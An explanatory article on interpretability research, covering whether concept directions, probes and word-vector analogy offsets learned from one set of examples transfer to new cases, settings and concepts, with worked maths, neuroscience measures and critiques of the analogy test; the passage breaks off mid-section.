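# Whether geometric relations learned for one concept carry over to other concepts in model activations

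## What it means for a learned direction to transfer

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers and transforms them in stages to produce an output. In a large language model, the type of network behind chatbots, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each stage is called a layer. The list of numbers at one layer for one token is an activation. A smaller model might use 4,096 numbers per activation, so each activation is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

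Much interpretability research, which tries to work out what neural networks compute, rests on the observation that many properties of a text correspond to directions in a model's activation space. Moving the activation along one direction makes the model's next words French, and moving it along another makes the pronouns female. A direction here is a vector that represents a concept, regardless of the vector's length. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a slider along each direction, with its position set anew by each input.

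Researchers estimate a direction from a set of examples and then use it on inputs that played no part in the estimate. The direction transfers if it still works on those inputs. Transfer matters because the examples researchers have often differ from the cases they care about. For instance, someone who wants to catch a model lying about its plans can collect many false statements about cities but very few real lies about plans.

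### An offset, a map and a probe

The simplest relation to learn is an offset, the difference between two vectors, such as the vector for "woman" minus the vector for "man". Averaging this difference over many pairs gives an estimate of a male-to-female direction. To test whether the direction transfers, researchers add it to the vector for a word outside those pairs and check whether the gender changes, as in the standard example of turning "king" into "queen". They add steering vectors to a model's activations in the same way, to push its output toward some behaviour.

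A relation map does more. It takes the activation $h_s$ of a subject, say France, to the activation $h_o$ of its object, Paris, by way of a matrix $W$ and a bias vector $b$:

$$h_o = W h_s + b$$

If $W$ leaves its input unchanged, the map just adds the same offset $b$ to every country. A full matrix can rotate and stretch, so France and Japan can move in different directions, but it requires estimating many more parameters. With 4,096 dimensions, $W$ has nearly 17 million, compared with 4,096 for an offset.

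A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that scores an activation without changing the model. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation by a weight and adds up the results to give a score that is, for example, high for French text and low for English.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why a probe's weights and an offset are different mathematical objects, even though both are lists of 4,096 numbers. If all activations are rewritten in new coordinates with one axis stretched tenfold, the offset's entry along that axis grows tenfold, but the probe's weight must shrink to a tenth to keep its readings the same. The angle between the two therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, and a direction that reads a concept well need not be the one that changes it.

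This work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes an activation as a sum of vectors, one for each concept present. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three readings of the hypothesis: that the offsets of all pairs differing in a concept share a direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector changes the concept while leaving other concepts alone. The strong version of the hypothesis holds that every concept a network uses is a direction. It has known counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version holds only that some concepts are directions.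 Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, object that nothing could refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that a failed concept was never among the "some". They recommend that researchers state the claim for one concept, in one model, at one layer, on one dataset.

### New cases, new settings, new concepts

Transfer to new cases means a learned direction or map works on unseen examples of the same concept or relation. For example, a researcher fits a country-to-capital map on France, Japan and a few other countries, and the map also gives Lima for Peru.

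A learned direction transfers to a new setting if it works for the same concept in another task, prompt format, language or subject area. For example, *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes on the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU and tested them unchanged on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions that also have four choices each. The probes reached 67.8% accuracy on the model DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% on GPT-OSS, compared with 25% for guessing. Further training on 19 of the new questions changed those figures by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

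A learned direction or map transfers to new concepts if it works for a relation or concept that it was not learned from. For example, a map fitted on countries and capitals would transfer if it also mapped companies to their CEOs. There is no reason to expect that it would. Lee and colleagues cite findings that linear maps capture the country–capital relation well and the company–CEO relation badly, although the models had learned both sets of facts. So success with capitals is not evidence that any linear map works for CEOs, let alone the same one.

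The linear representation hypothesis doesn't imply transfer either, because it is a claim about one concept at a time. In Park and colleagues' version, concepts that can vary independently should even lie at right angles, under a suitable measure of angle. Gender and language can vary independently, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. If they do lie at right angles, a gender probe should be useless for telling French from English. A direction can carry over to a new concept only if the two concepts overlap inside the model, and researchers have to establish that overlap separately.

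It can be hard to tell a new setting from a new concept. Lee and colleagues point out that "gender" means turning "king" into "queen" in one study and a bias in sentences about nurses in another. These could be one concept in two settings or two concepts that share an English word. The dataset labels aren't enough to decide between these, and the answer depends partly on whether one direction works for both.

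Papers often report that a direction transfers to new cases, and readers often take this to mean that it transfers to new concepts. A typical experiment splits one dataset at random, trains on one part and tests on the other. People then cite the good score as evidence that "the model has a direction for truth", or for deception, in general. Lee and colleagues counted 16 papers that used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023 and 612 by December 2025. Many of these papers cite the hypothesis only to justify a linear method, and Lee and colleagues warn that borrowing support from other layers or unrelated features creates an illusion of justification.

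*From Signals to Transfer* (2026), a study of probes that estimate a model's uncertainty, scores each probe separately on its training dataset, on another dataset for the same task (such as a second question-answering dataset), and on a different task. On average, scores dropped clearly outside the training dataset, most of all on different tasks. Probes on raw activations lost much of the lead they had on the training dataset. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, note that earlier work found probes failing after changes as slight as a negation or a new prompt format.

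### A probe trained on red shapes and used on blue ones

A small example shows what the numbers mean. It is adapted from the theory of training in *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026). A network sees squares and circles, some red and some blue. The activations for red squares scatter around one point, and those for red circles scatter around another point 3 units away. The centres for blue squares and blue circles are also 3 units apart. The scatter has standard deviation 1 in every direction.

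Suppose we now train a shape probe on only the red examples. Its direction runs from the centre of the red circles to the centre of the red squares. The blue examples have their own shape direction, from the centre of the blue circles to the centre of the blue squares. We write $a$ for the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and -1 if they are opposite.

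Measured along the red probe, the blue centres are $3a$ apart. Draw one blue square and one blue circle at random and subtract the circle's score from the square's. The difference averages $3a$, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$, because the variances of the two scores add. The chance that the square scores higher is then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{3a}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the normal distribution. AUROC is the usual yardstick for probes: the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Ying and colleagues state the general form, with the gap between the classes divided by the noise in place of $3a$. The table adds the accuracy for a cut-off halfway between the blue centres, from a formula of Yang and colleagues.

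| Cosine $a$ | Gap along the red probe | AUROC on blue shapes | Accuracy on blue shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 77% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| -0.5 | -1.5 | 0.14 | 23% |

A cosine of 0.5 means the two directions are 60 degrees apart, yet the AUROC is still 0.86. If the classes were 6 units apart, it would be 0.98. A high score on new data therefore doesn't show that two directions coincide, because even a poorly aligned probe can separate classes that are far enough apart.

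The two bottom rows are easy to confuse. At an AUROC of 0.50, the red probe carries no information about blue shapes, though the activations still contain that information in another direction, since a probe trained on blue would get 0.98. At 0.14, the red probe is informative but has the wrong sign, and flipping it raises the score to 0.86. A score reliably below 0.5 therefore means that the direction is reversed rather than missing. Averages can hide this, since a probe that scores 0.86 in one setting and 0.14 in another averages 0.50, the same as chance. Detecting the flipped sign also requires labelled examples from the new setting, which is a drawback if the probe was meant to work without them.

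Reversals occur in real data. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* trained a classifier to tell from brain activity whether a player's own position was on the left or right of a screen. The classifier scored 0.73 when applied to the position of the prey the player had chosen, and 0.32 when applied to the prey the player had not chosen. Both scores were far from those obtained with shuffled labels, and the paper interprets the lower one as an inverted axis.

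Unlike a real model, the example has equal noise in every direction. If the cosine stays at 0.5 but the part of the red probe that points away from the blue shape direction lies along an axis where the noise has standard deviation 3, the AUROC falls from 0.86 to about 0.66. With the same cosine and no noise along that axis, it rises to 0.98. Ying and colleagues found that the plain cosine between two probes explained between 6% and 72% of the variation in transfer in Llama and Qwen models, depending on the model, layer and subject. A version of the cosine that gives more weight to directions in which the new data vary explained at least 93% in every case. But it requires a second probe trained on labelled data from the new setting, so it is better for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

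There are two more reasons to be careful with cosines. First, Park and colleagues show that stretching a model's final-layer activations, and compensating in the vectors for the output words, can change the cosines while leaving every prediction unchanged. Second, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so finding two concepts at right angles is weak evidence of anything. A cosine of 0.2 is far beyond chance but not much use, since it gives an AUROC of 0.66 in the shapes example.

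### Two measures from neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same problem with brain recordings, and interpretability researchers have adopted two of their measures. Both come from *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020). Two monkeys responded to images under two sets of rules, which switched without warning. The context (which set of rules was in force), the reward and the correct action together defined eight types of trial. These eight types can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and each division is a variable that a linear classifier might decode.

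Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is a classifier's accuracy on types of trial that it never saw in training. The main analysis divided the eight trial types into two groups of four, trained the classifier on three types from each group, tested it on the remaining type from each, and averaged the accuracy over all possible choices of held-out types. Ordinary decoding trains and tests on trials of all eight types, so it measures transfer to new cases but not, as CCGP does, to new settings.

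The parallelism score needs no classifier. Each type of trial on one side of the division is paired with a type on the other side, and subtracting their average activities gives four offsets. The score is the highest average cosine between these offsets across all 24 ways of pairing. With only red and blue shapes, pairing each square with the circle of its own colour gives the cosine $a$.

In one part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, ordinary decoding of the context was about 90% accurate while CCGP was at chance. The same split appeared in a small artificial network trained on handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was large or small. A linear classifier could read nearly all of the 35 possible divisions of the digits almost perfectly from the last hidden layer, including arbitrary ones that the network had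 no use for. High accuracy on familiar conditions is easy to get because, with a few classes in a space of many dimensions, some plane will separate almost any grouping. CCGP was clearly above chance only for the two divisions the network was trained to report.

In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, learning improved the decoding of shape across two sets of stimuli but did not change decoding within a set. The neurons' preferences for shape in the two sets were not significantly correlated early in training (0.15) but were clearly correlated afterwards (0.48).

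A high parallelism score usually goes with a high CCGP, but Bernardi and colleagues describe exceptions, two of which the shapes can illustrate. If the directions are exactly parallel but the blue classes are only 1 unit apart instead of 3, the AUROC on blue drops from 0.98 to 0.76. If the blue classes stay 3 units apart but the change from red to blue also shifts every shape by 1.5 units along the probe, the AUROC stays at 0.98 because the ranking is unchanged. However, half of the blue circles now land above the cut-off learned on red, and accuracy falls from 93% to 75%.

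*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports something similar in an image model, DINOv3, using probes for animals' positions that were trained on one visual style and tested on another. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was about 0.76 across styles, compared with zero or less for an untrained copy of the network. But the two styles put the features on different scales, so the raw predictions could be worse than always guessing the average. Across all the probed quantities, $R^2$ went as low as -58.8, where guessing the average would score 0. This kind of transfer is enough for ranking inputs but not for an alarm with a fixed threshold.

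*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) reports parallelism scores from brain scans of people who followed 64 combinations of rules. In the brain regions with significant alignment, the scores averaged 0.15 for sensory rules, 0.22 for logical rules and 0.29 for motor rules. Noise in scans pulls such cosines toward zero, so the true alignment is probably higher, but these scores are far below 1, the value for parallel directions.

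Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied both measures to Llama and Qwen models on a text version of a rule-switching task. In some sessions, a model inferred from a single error that all the rules had reversed, and in those sessions its activations showed the geometry that the two measures detect. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task raised the parallelism score by about 33% and CCGP by about 13%. Training the higher layers directly toward that geometry instead made such sessions 2.7 times as common.

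## Word-vector analogies

The idea that a direction learned from one example also works on others became popular with word vectors. A word vector, or word embedding, is a fixed list of numbers, often 300, that represents one word. Unlike an activation, it doesn't depend on the sentence, so "bank" has the same vector in "river bank" as in "bank loan". Programs such as word2vec learn the vectors by training a small network on large amounts of text to predict words from their neighbours. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

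The standard example from this work uses the offset from "man" to "woman" to turn "king" into "queen". This is a claim of transfer, since the offset comes from a different pair of words. The idea that pairs with the same relation form a parallelogram is older than word2vec. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, trace it to a 1973 model by Rumelhart and Abrahamson, who found that it worked well for a small set of animal words.

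### How the analogy test works

Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, turned the king example, which Mikolov had reported in earlier work, into a large test. Each question consists of two word pairs with the same relation, $a : a^*$ and $b : b^*$, and the task is to find $b^*$ from the other three words. With "man", "woman" and "king" as $a$, $a^*$ and $b$, the method returns

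$$\hat{b} = \underset{x \,\in\, V \setminus \{a,\, a^*,\, b\}}{\arg\max} \; \cos(x,\; b - a + a^*)$$

where $V$ is the vocabulary. In words, it adds the offset $a^* - a$ to the start word $b$ and picks the word whose vector is closest in angle to the result, leaving out the three input words.

The test set, often called the Google set, covers 14 relations, such as country and capital, adjective and comparative, and singular and plural. Mikolov and colleagues wrote the word pairs by hand and combined them into 19,544 questions. An answer counted as correct only if it was exactly the expected word, so synonyms counted as wrong. The best vectors got 65.6% right, while a random guess from the vocabulary would almost never be right. Averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

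In the paper's examples, the offset between France and Paris took Japan to Tokyo, and even took Florida to Tallahassee, although Florida isn't a country. But the offset between Microsoft and Ballmer, its chief executive at the time, took Google to Yahoo rather than to Google's chief executive.

### When the input words can be answers

The method depends on discarding the input words, which Mikolov and colleagues mention only in a parenthesis. *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) ran the Google questions on word2vec vectors with the input words allowed as answers. The nearest word to $b - a + a^*$ was $b$ itself in 93% of cases and $a^*$ in another 5%. So the arithmetic typically returns an input word such as "king", and the correct answer, such as "queen", is nearest in at most 2% of cases.

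There are two explanations for this. Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found a similar pattern on another test set and suggested that the offset is usually too small to move $b$ to a different word. But Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that offsets in Google's word2vec vectors are about as long as the word vectors themselves. These offsets are long enough to reach a different word, but adding one to $b$ moves it away from every word in the vocabulary, including the correct answer.

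We can work out how parallel the offsets would need to be. Write $o_a = a^* - a$ and $o_b = b^* - b$, and suppose that all word vectors have length 1. Then $b + o_a$ is closer in angle to $b^*$ than to $b$ exactly when

$$o_a \cdot o_b > 1 - b \cdot b^*$$

Fournier and colleagues write that the similarity of the offsets must compensate for the difference between $b$ and $b^*$. The squared length of $o_b$ is $2(1 - b \cdot b^*)$, so if the two offsets are equally long, the condition is that their cosine exceeds 0.5, meaning they are less than 60 degrees apart. Fournier and colleagues measured average cosines of about 0.3 for grammatical endings, such as plurals and past tenses, and 0.2 or less for other types of relation, which helps explain why the arithmetic usually returns the start word.

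The offsets may still have something in common, because returning exactly the right word from a whole vocabulary is much harder than separating two classes. In the earlier example of red and blue shapes, a probe with a cosine of 0.3 to the right direction still has an AUROC of 0.74.

One could also defend the rule against input words because a person solving the analogy would exclude them too. Linzen agrees but argues that building the rule into the solver makes its success weaker evidence about the geometry of the vectors. The rule has also distorted evidence about gender bias in word vectors because, as *Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) points out, it forces "man is to doctor as woman is to" to produce a word other than "doctor".

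### How much of the score comes from the offset

Once the input words are out of the running, "queen" might win just because it is the closest remaining word to "king". Fournier and colleagues make this precise by splitting up the score of the correct answer. Leaving aside the lengths of the vectors, it is

$$(b + o_a) \cdot b^* = b \cdot b^* + o_a \cdot o_b + o_a \cdot b$$

The term $b \cdot b^*$ is the within-pair similarity, which here measures how similar "king" and "queen" are. Offset similarity, $o_a \cdot o_b$, measures how well the man–woman offset matches the king–queen offset. The remaining term, $o_a \cdot b$, compares the man–woman offset with "king" and doesn't involve the answer. Only offset similarity bears on whether a direction transfers. It was positive for all 40 relations that Fournier and colleagues examined, but almost always smaller than within-pair similarity.

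Linzen tested how much analogy accuracy depends on the offset $a^* - a$ by using baselines that omit or reverse part of the formula. Only-B ignores the example pair and returns the nearest neighbour of $b$. Ignore-A adds $a^*$ to $b$ without subtracting $a$. Add-Opposite subtracts the offset from $b$ instead of adding it, which should give wrong answers if accuracy depends on the offset. On plurals, Only-B was right 70% of the time and Add-Opposite 45%. A high score on plurals therefore mostly shows that a noun's plural tends to be its nearest neighbour.

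The offset did contribute, because the full method beat all of these baselines in every category. Overall, it scored 0.60, compared with 0.31 for Ignore-A and 0.24 for Only-B. But its accuracy ranged from 0.13 to 0.90 across the 14 categories, with high accuracy on capitals and comparatives and low accuracy on currencies and adverbs.

The raw score can also be misleading when choosing between sets of vectors. Linzen compared three sets trained with different numbers of neighbouring words. The set that used only two words on each side had the lowest accuracy, 0.53, but the largest lead over Ignore-A and Only-B, so it gave the most evidence of consistent offsets.

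Another check is to reverse the questions, since a consistent offset should work equally well in both directions with only its sign flipped. When Linzen reversed the questions about US cities and their states, accuracy fell from 0.69 to 0.17, partly because many cities share a state and no single offset can lead from California to both Sacramento and Stockton. However, accuracy also fell from 0.90 to 0.53 for well-known capitals and their countries, where each country has one capital. Across categories, the change in accuracy after reversal correlated at 0.72 with the change for Only-B, which doesn't use the offset.

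Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had already shown that the method can be described without mentioning offsets. If all vectors have length 1, it returns the word $x$ with the highest value of

$$\cos(x, b) + \cos(x, a^*) - \cos(x, a)$$

The analogy method adds and subtracts similarities to find a word that is similar to "king" and "woman" but not to "man". One large similarity can outweigh the others. For "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the method returned Mosul, another Iraqi city. Iraq, being a country, was slightly more similar to England than Mosul was (0.153 against 0.130), but Mosul was much more similar to Baghdad (0.755 against 0.631). Multiplying and dividing the similarities instead gave Iraq and raised accuracy on the Google set from 62.7% to 66.7%. With this change, vectors of plain co-occurrence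 statistics did just as well (68.2%), so the regularities come from which words appear near each other in the text, and word2vec merely preserves them.

Levy and Goldberg also tried using only the direction of the offset, picking the word $x$ for which $x - b$ was most nearly parallel to $a^* - a$, however far away $x$ was. Accuracy fell to 14.5% on the Google set, and from 54.0% to 9.3% on a set of grammatical questions, because many female words lie in roughly the right direction from "king" and most have nothing to do with royalty. When the task was to rank a short list of pairs that were already related, direction alone did better than the full method (44.8% against 38.5%).

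I don't think this makes within-pair similarity a mere nuisance, though.

If "king" and "queen" differ mainly in gender, they should be similar in every other respect, and a method that finds "queen" has to use that similarity. But this similarity isn't evidence that the gender offset is the same for every pair of words.

### A harder test set

The Google set also flatters the method through its choice of relations. Two of its categories both pair capitals with countries, and together they supply 57% of the questions about meaning rather than grammar. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced alternative, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, ten relations in each of four types:

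- Inflectional morphology covers grammatical forms of the same word (student:students, follow:followed).
- Derivational morphology covers new words made with prefixes and suffixes (create:recreate, same:sameness).
- Encyclopedic semantics covers facts about the world (Athens:Greece, dog:bark, blood:red).
- Lexicographic semantics covers relations between meanings, such as synonyms and opposites (sofa:couch, up:down).

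Vectors from GloVe, a widely used alternative to word2vec, scored 80.4% on the Google set but 28.5% on BATS, even though BATS accepts several answers to some questions. Only three of the ten derivational relations in BATS reached 20%.

Accuracy can differ as much within a type of relation as between types. Gladkova and colleagues tested vectors that they made by compressing co-occurrence statistics. With a window of three words, these vectors scored 77% on capitals and 71% on regular plurals, but 2% on animals and their young and 0% on animals and their shelters. They scored 25% on male and female words, the relation behind the king example.

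Rogers and colleagues found that the method's accuracy on BATS depends heavily on how close the answer's vector is to the start word's. With GloVe vectors, accuracy was 59% on inflectional questions, 26% on encyclopedic ones and 8% on derivational ones. Forms of the same word have similar vectors because they appear in similar contexts, but adding a suffix such as "-ness" changes the part of speech and moves the vector further away.

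The result of a word-vector analogy depends heavily on the example pair, even for a prefix with a meaning as simple as "re-". Rogers and colleagues took ten pairs of verbs with and without this prefix and applied the offset from each pair to "marry". Only apply:reapply gave "remarry". Acquire:reacquire gave "fiancée", tell:retell gave "betrothed", engage:reengage gave "eloped", and the other six gave "marries" or "marrying". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same every time, so the differences must come from the offsets.

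### Shuffled pairs as a control

If analogy accuracy is a poor measure of whether offsets agree, the obvious alternative is to compare the offsets directly. Fournier and colleagues define the offset concentration score (OCS) of a relation as the average cosine between the offsets of its $N$ word pairs:

$$\text{OCS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(o_i, o_j)$$

But a positive score can also come from a direction that leads from countries to capitals in general, without picking out the right capital for each country. If country names occupy one region of the space and capital cities another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly the same way, including the offsets from France to Beijing and from China to Paris.

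The pairing consistency score (PCS) controls for this. Fournier and colleagues keep the countries in place, shuffle the capitals so that no country is paired with its own, and compute the cosines between the shuffled offsets. The PCS is the chance that two true offsets are more parallel than two shuffled ones, averaged over 50 shuffles. This is an AUROC, so a score of 0.5 means that true offsets tend to be no more parallel than shuffled ones.

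The table gives the results for word2vec on BATS. The last two columns come from *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025), which reran BATS on thirteen embedding models. The paper compares the standard analogy method with a baseline that just returns the nearest neighbour of an input word.

| Relation type | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS | Analogy accuracy | Nearest-neighbour baseline |
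|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 | 78% | 39% |
| Derivational | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 | 32% | 20% |
| Encyclopedic | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 | 14% | 7% |
| Lexicographic | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 | 6% | 7% |

Inflectional relations clearly pass the shuffle test, and derivational relations pass by a moderate margin. Encyclopedic relations barely pass. Their offsets are more parallel on average than those of derivational relations, but most of that agreement remains after shuffling because it reflects where countries and capitals lie as groups. Lexicographic relations have almost no common direction, and the analogy method does no better on them than the nearest-neighbour baseline.

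Fournier and colleagues tested both scores on artificial relations with no correct pairing, such as singular nouns matched with random past-tense verbs. The PCS stayed at 0.5, as it should, but the OCS didn't stay at zero, and for some artificial sets it was higher than for the real ones.

The PCS can also favor different vectors than accuracy does. In the same experiment, accuracy on inflectional analogies was 36% for Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that draws on both text and a database of general knowledge, and 69% for word2vec, but Numberbatch had the higher PCS, 0.924 against 0.851. Across the six sets of vectors that Fournier and colleagues tested, the PCS ranged from 0.65 to 0.92 for inflectional relations and from 0.51 to 0.55 for lexicographic ones.

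These measurements also help to explain why averaging ten examples improved the original results. If any two offsets of a relation are equally long and have a cosine of 0.295, the average of ten has a cosine of about 0.49 with an eleventh, because averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each pair. With these numbers, adding more examples cannot raise the cosine above about 0.54, because the pair being tested has peculiarities of its own.

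The standard analogy test is still used alongside direct comparison of offsets. *[b] = [d]* (2026), a study of analogies between speech sounds, describes offset-based tests as more robust but relies mainly on the standard test. Languages have few pairs of sounds that differ in a single feature, and an offset-based test would have left only 36 of 236 analogies on one dataset.

### Which regularities hold up

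Plurals, verb forms and many other grammatical relations do have common directions, since the offsets between correctly paired words are more parallel than those between randomly paired words. But these directions are much weaker than the king example suggests, because individual pairs deviate widely from them. The evidence for relations of meaning is patchy. A few encyclopedic relations may have consistent offsets despite the category's low average PCS, since capitals did much better than animal shelters.

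Some relations, such as synonymy, cannot have a common direction. If sofa:couch is a pair of synonyms, so is couch:sofa, and its offset points in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues compared the cosines between word pairs' offsets with people's ratings of how similar the pairs' relations were. The cosines matched the ratings best for relations between someone who acts and the tool they use, such as soldier:gun, and did not match them at all for synonyms and contrasts.

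They also found that one pair of words can have several relations. People might see nurse:patient as similar to mother:baby, because both involve care, and mother:baby as similar to frog:tadpole, because both involve a parent and its young. But nurse:patient is not much like frog:tadpole. A single offset for mother:baby can't be nearly parallel to the offsets for both other pairs unless those two offsets are also fairly parallel to each other. An offset from one pair also doesn't show which of the pair's relations the researcher had in mind.

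When an offset fails, the vectors may still contain the information in another form. Rogers and colleagues discuss LRCos, a method that trains a classifier to recognise the kind of word wanted, such as words for women, and then picks the word of that kind most similar to "king". LRCos worked just as well when the input words were allowed as answers. In Mahajan and colleagues' experiments with word2vec, it got 60% of derivational questions right, compared with 38% for an offset averaged over many pairs. But the averaged offset did slightly better on encyclopedic questions, with 27% to LRCos's 22%.

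Results are still uneven with newer models. Mahajan and colleagues fed single words to several large language models and used the last-layer activations as word vectors. With the standard analogy method, Llama 2 scored 14% on BATS and Llama 3 scored 5%, well below word2vec's 32%. The last layer is used to predict the next token, however, so it may represent word meanings poorly. ADA-002, which OpenAI built to produce embeddings, scored highest at 41%. Almost all of its lead over word2vec came from derivational relations, where it scored 68% to word2vec's 32%, perhaps because it processes words in pieces and "sameness" shares a piece with "same". The two models scored within four percentage points of each other on each of the other three types of relation.

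## Word pairs and contexts inside large language models

Unlike a word vector, a large language model's activation for "king" depends on all the text before it, so the offset from "king" to "queen" can change from one sentence to the next. The parallelogram can fail because different word pairs have different offsets in the same context, as they often do with word vectors, or because a single pair has different offsets in different contexts.

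### Word pairs in the output vectors

Language models also contain one set of vectors that ignores context. A model chooses its next token by comparing its final activation $\lambda(x)$ for the text $x$ with a fixed output vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

Park and colleagues looked for concept directions among these output vectors in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They tested 27 concepts: 22 from BATS, four translations between languages, and one that paired common words with rarer synonyms. For each word pair, they averaged the offsets of the concept's other pairs and measured how far that pair's own offset went in the average direction. The held-out pairs lined up with this direction much better than random pairs of words did for every concept except the relation between things and their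 parts.

This test is easier than Fournier and colleagues' shuffled-pair test, which word2vec's encyclopedic relations barely passed. Random pairs mostly have nothing to do with countries or capitals, so even the offset from France to Beijing might stand out from them. The result therefore shows that Llama 2 has a general direction from countries to capitals, but not that this direction distinguishes a country's own capital from others.

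Park and colleagues also worked out a formula for the measure of angle that puts independent concepts at right angles. They assumed that if you draw a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Such concepts are then uncorrelated across the vocabulary, and they end up at right angles if you rescale the space so that the output vectors vary equally in every direction. The resulting inner product of two offsets $u$ and $v$ is

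$$\langle u, v \rangle = u^\top \, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1} \, v$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. The assumptions allow other formulas too, with one free parameter per dimension, and this is the simplest choice.

By this measure, most of the 27 directions were nearly at right angles to each other. Directions for related concepts overlapped, as among the ten that involve verbs and among the four language pairs. Some of that overlap comes from how the directions are calculated, since French-to-German and French-to-Spanish both subtract French. The critique *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that such right angles appear almost everywhere, even where they should not. Random directions would also be nearly at right angles, so the finding is weak evidence that the model represents these concepts separately.

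The directions also carried over from single words to running text. The French-to-Spanish direction separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones, and the male-to-female direction did not. But this follows almost directly from how the model picks its next token. For any pair of words $y_0$ and $y_1$,

$$\lambda(x) \cdot \big(\gamma(y_1) - \gamma(y_0)\big) = \log \frac{P(y_1 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \mid x)}$$

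so scoring a passage with the averaged offset measures how much more probable the model makes Spanish words than French ones as the next word. It would be strange if Spanish words weren't more probable after Spanish text.

The method works only for concepts that have two values and suitable pairs of single-token words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can stand for several concepts. Lee and colleagues give the example of a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, a concept with no obvious counterpart to form a pair. Park and colleagues left the intermediate layers to later research.

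### Analogies in a model's answers and in its activations

Parallelograms have fit the activations of those layers less well. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave six language models 846 word analogies that people had completed in an earlier study. They asked 390 people to rate about 4,000 completed analogies from 1 to 7 by how similar the two relations were. Answers from five of the six models were rated slightly higher than people's answers, by 0.08 to 0.18 points, because people gave more poor answers. The advantage disappeared when only the most common answers were compared.

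The support for the parallelogram theory comes from GloVe word embeddings, which are separate from all six models. For an analogy $A:B::C:D$, Liu and colleagues measured the cosine between the GloVe offsets $B - A$ and $D - C$. The models' advantage over people in ratings was larger on analogies where the models' answers made better parallelograms. Similarity between $C$ and $D$, which accounts for much of the accuracy on older analogy tests, did not explain this advantage.

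Parallelograms partly describe what people like in an analogy, but models do not necessarily use them to find analogies. Liu and colleagues tested this by computing the same cosines from activations at every fourth layer of the four open models. GloVe cosines predicted the ratings with a coefficient of 0.193, compared with 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B and between 0.033 and 0.041 for the other three. The models' coefficients were for words presented alone, and they were even lower when the words appeared inside the analogy and their activations reflected that context. Liu and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that the models represent parallelograms internally.

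I'd put it a little less strongly, because human ratings only indirectly test whether offsets agree, and plain cosines can miss a parallelogram that would appear in other coordinates.

Training can also add parallelogram structure to a set of vectors. Liu and colleagues fitted a single transformation of all GloVe vectors on 123,454 analogies, leaving out every word pair that appeared in the test answers. The top-ranked word for $B - A + C$ then matched a human answer 9.8% of the time, up from 4.8%, and a model's answer 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3%. The improvement carried over to new word pairs, but the top-ranked word still usually failed to match the answer.

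### Words bound to roles

The evidence is much better for a single pair of words in different sentences. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* explains why, by treating a sentence as a set of fillers (words) in roles (subject, verb and object). Each filler has a vector $f$ and each role a vector $r$. Binding them means multiplying every entry of $f$ by every entry of $r$, which gives a matrix $f r^\top$. The activation $h$ is then a linear function of the sum of these matrices:

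$$h = W \, \mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

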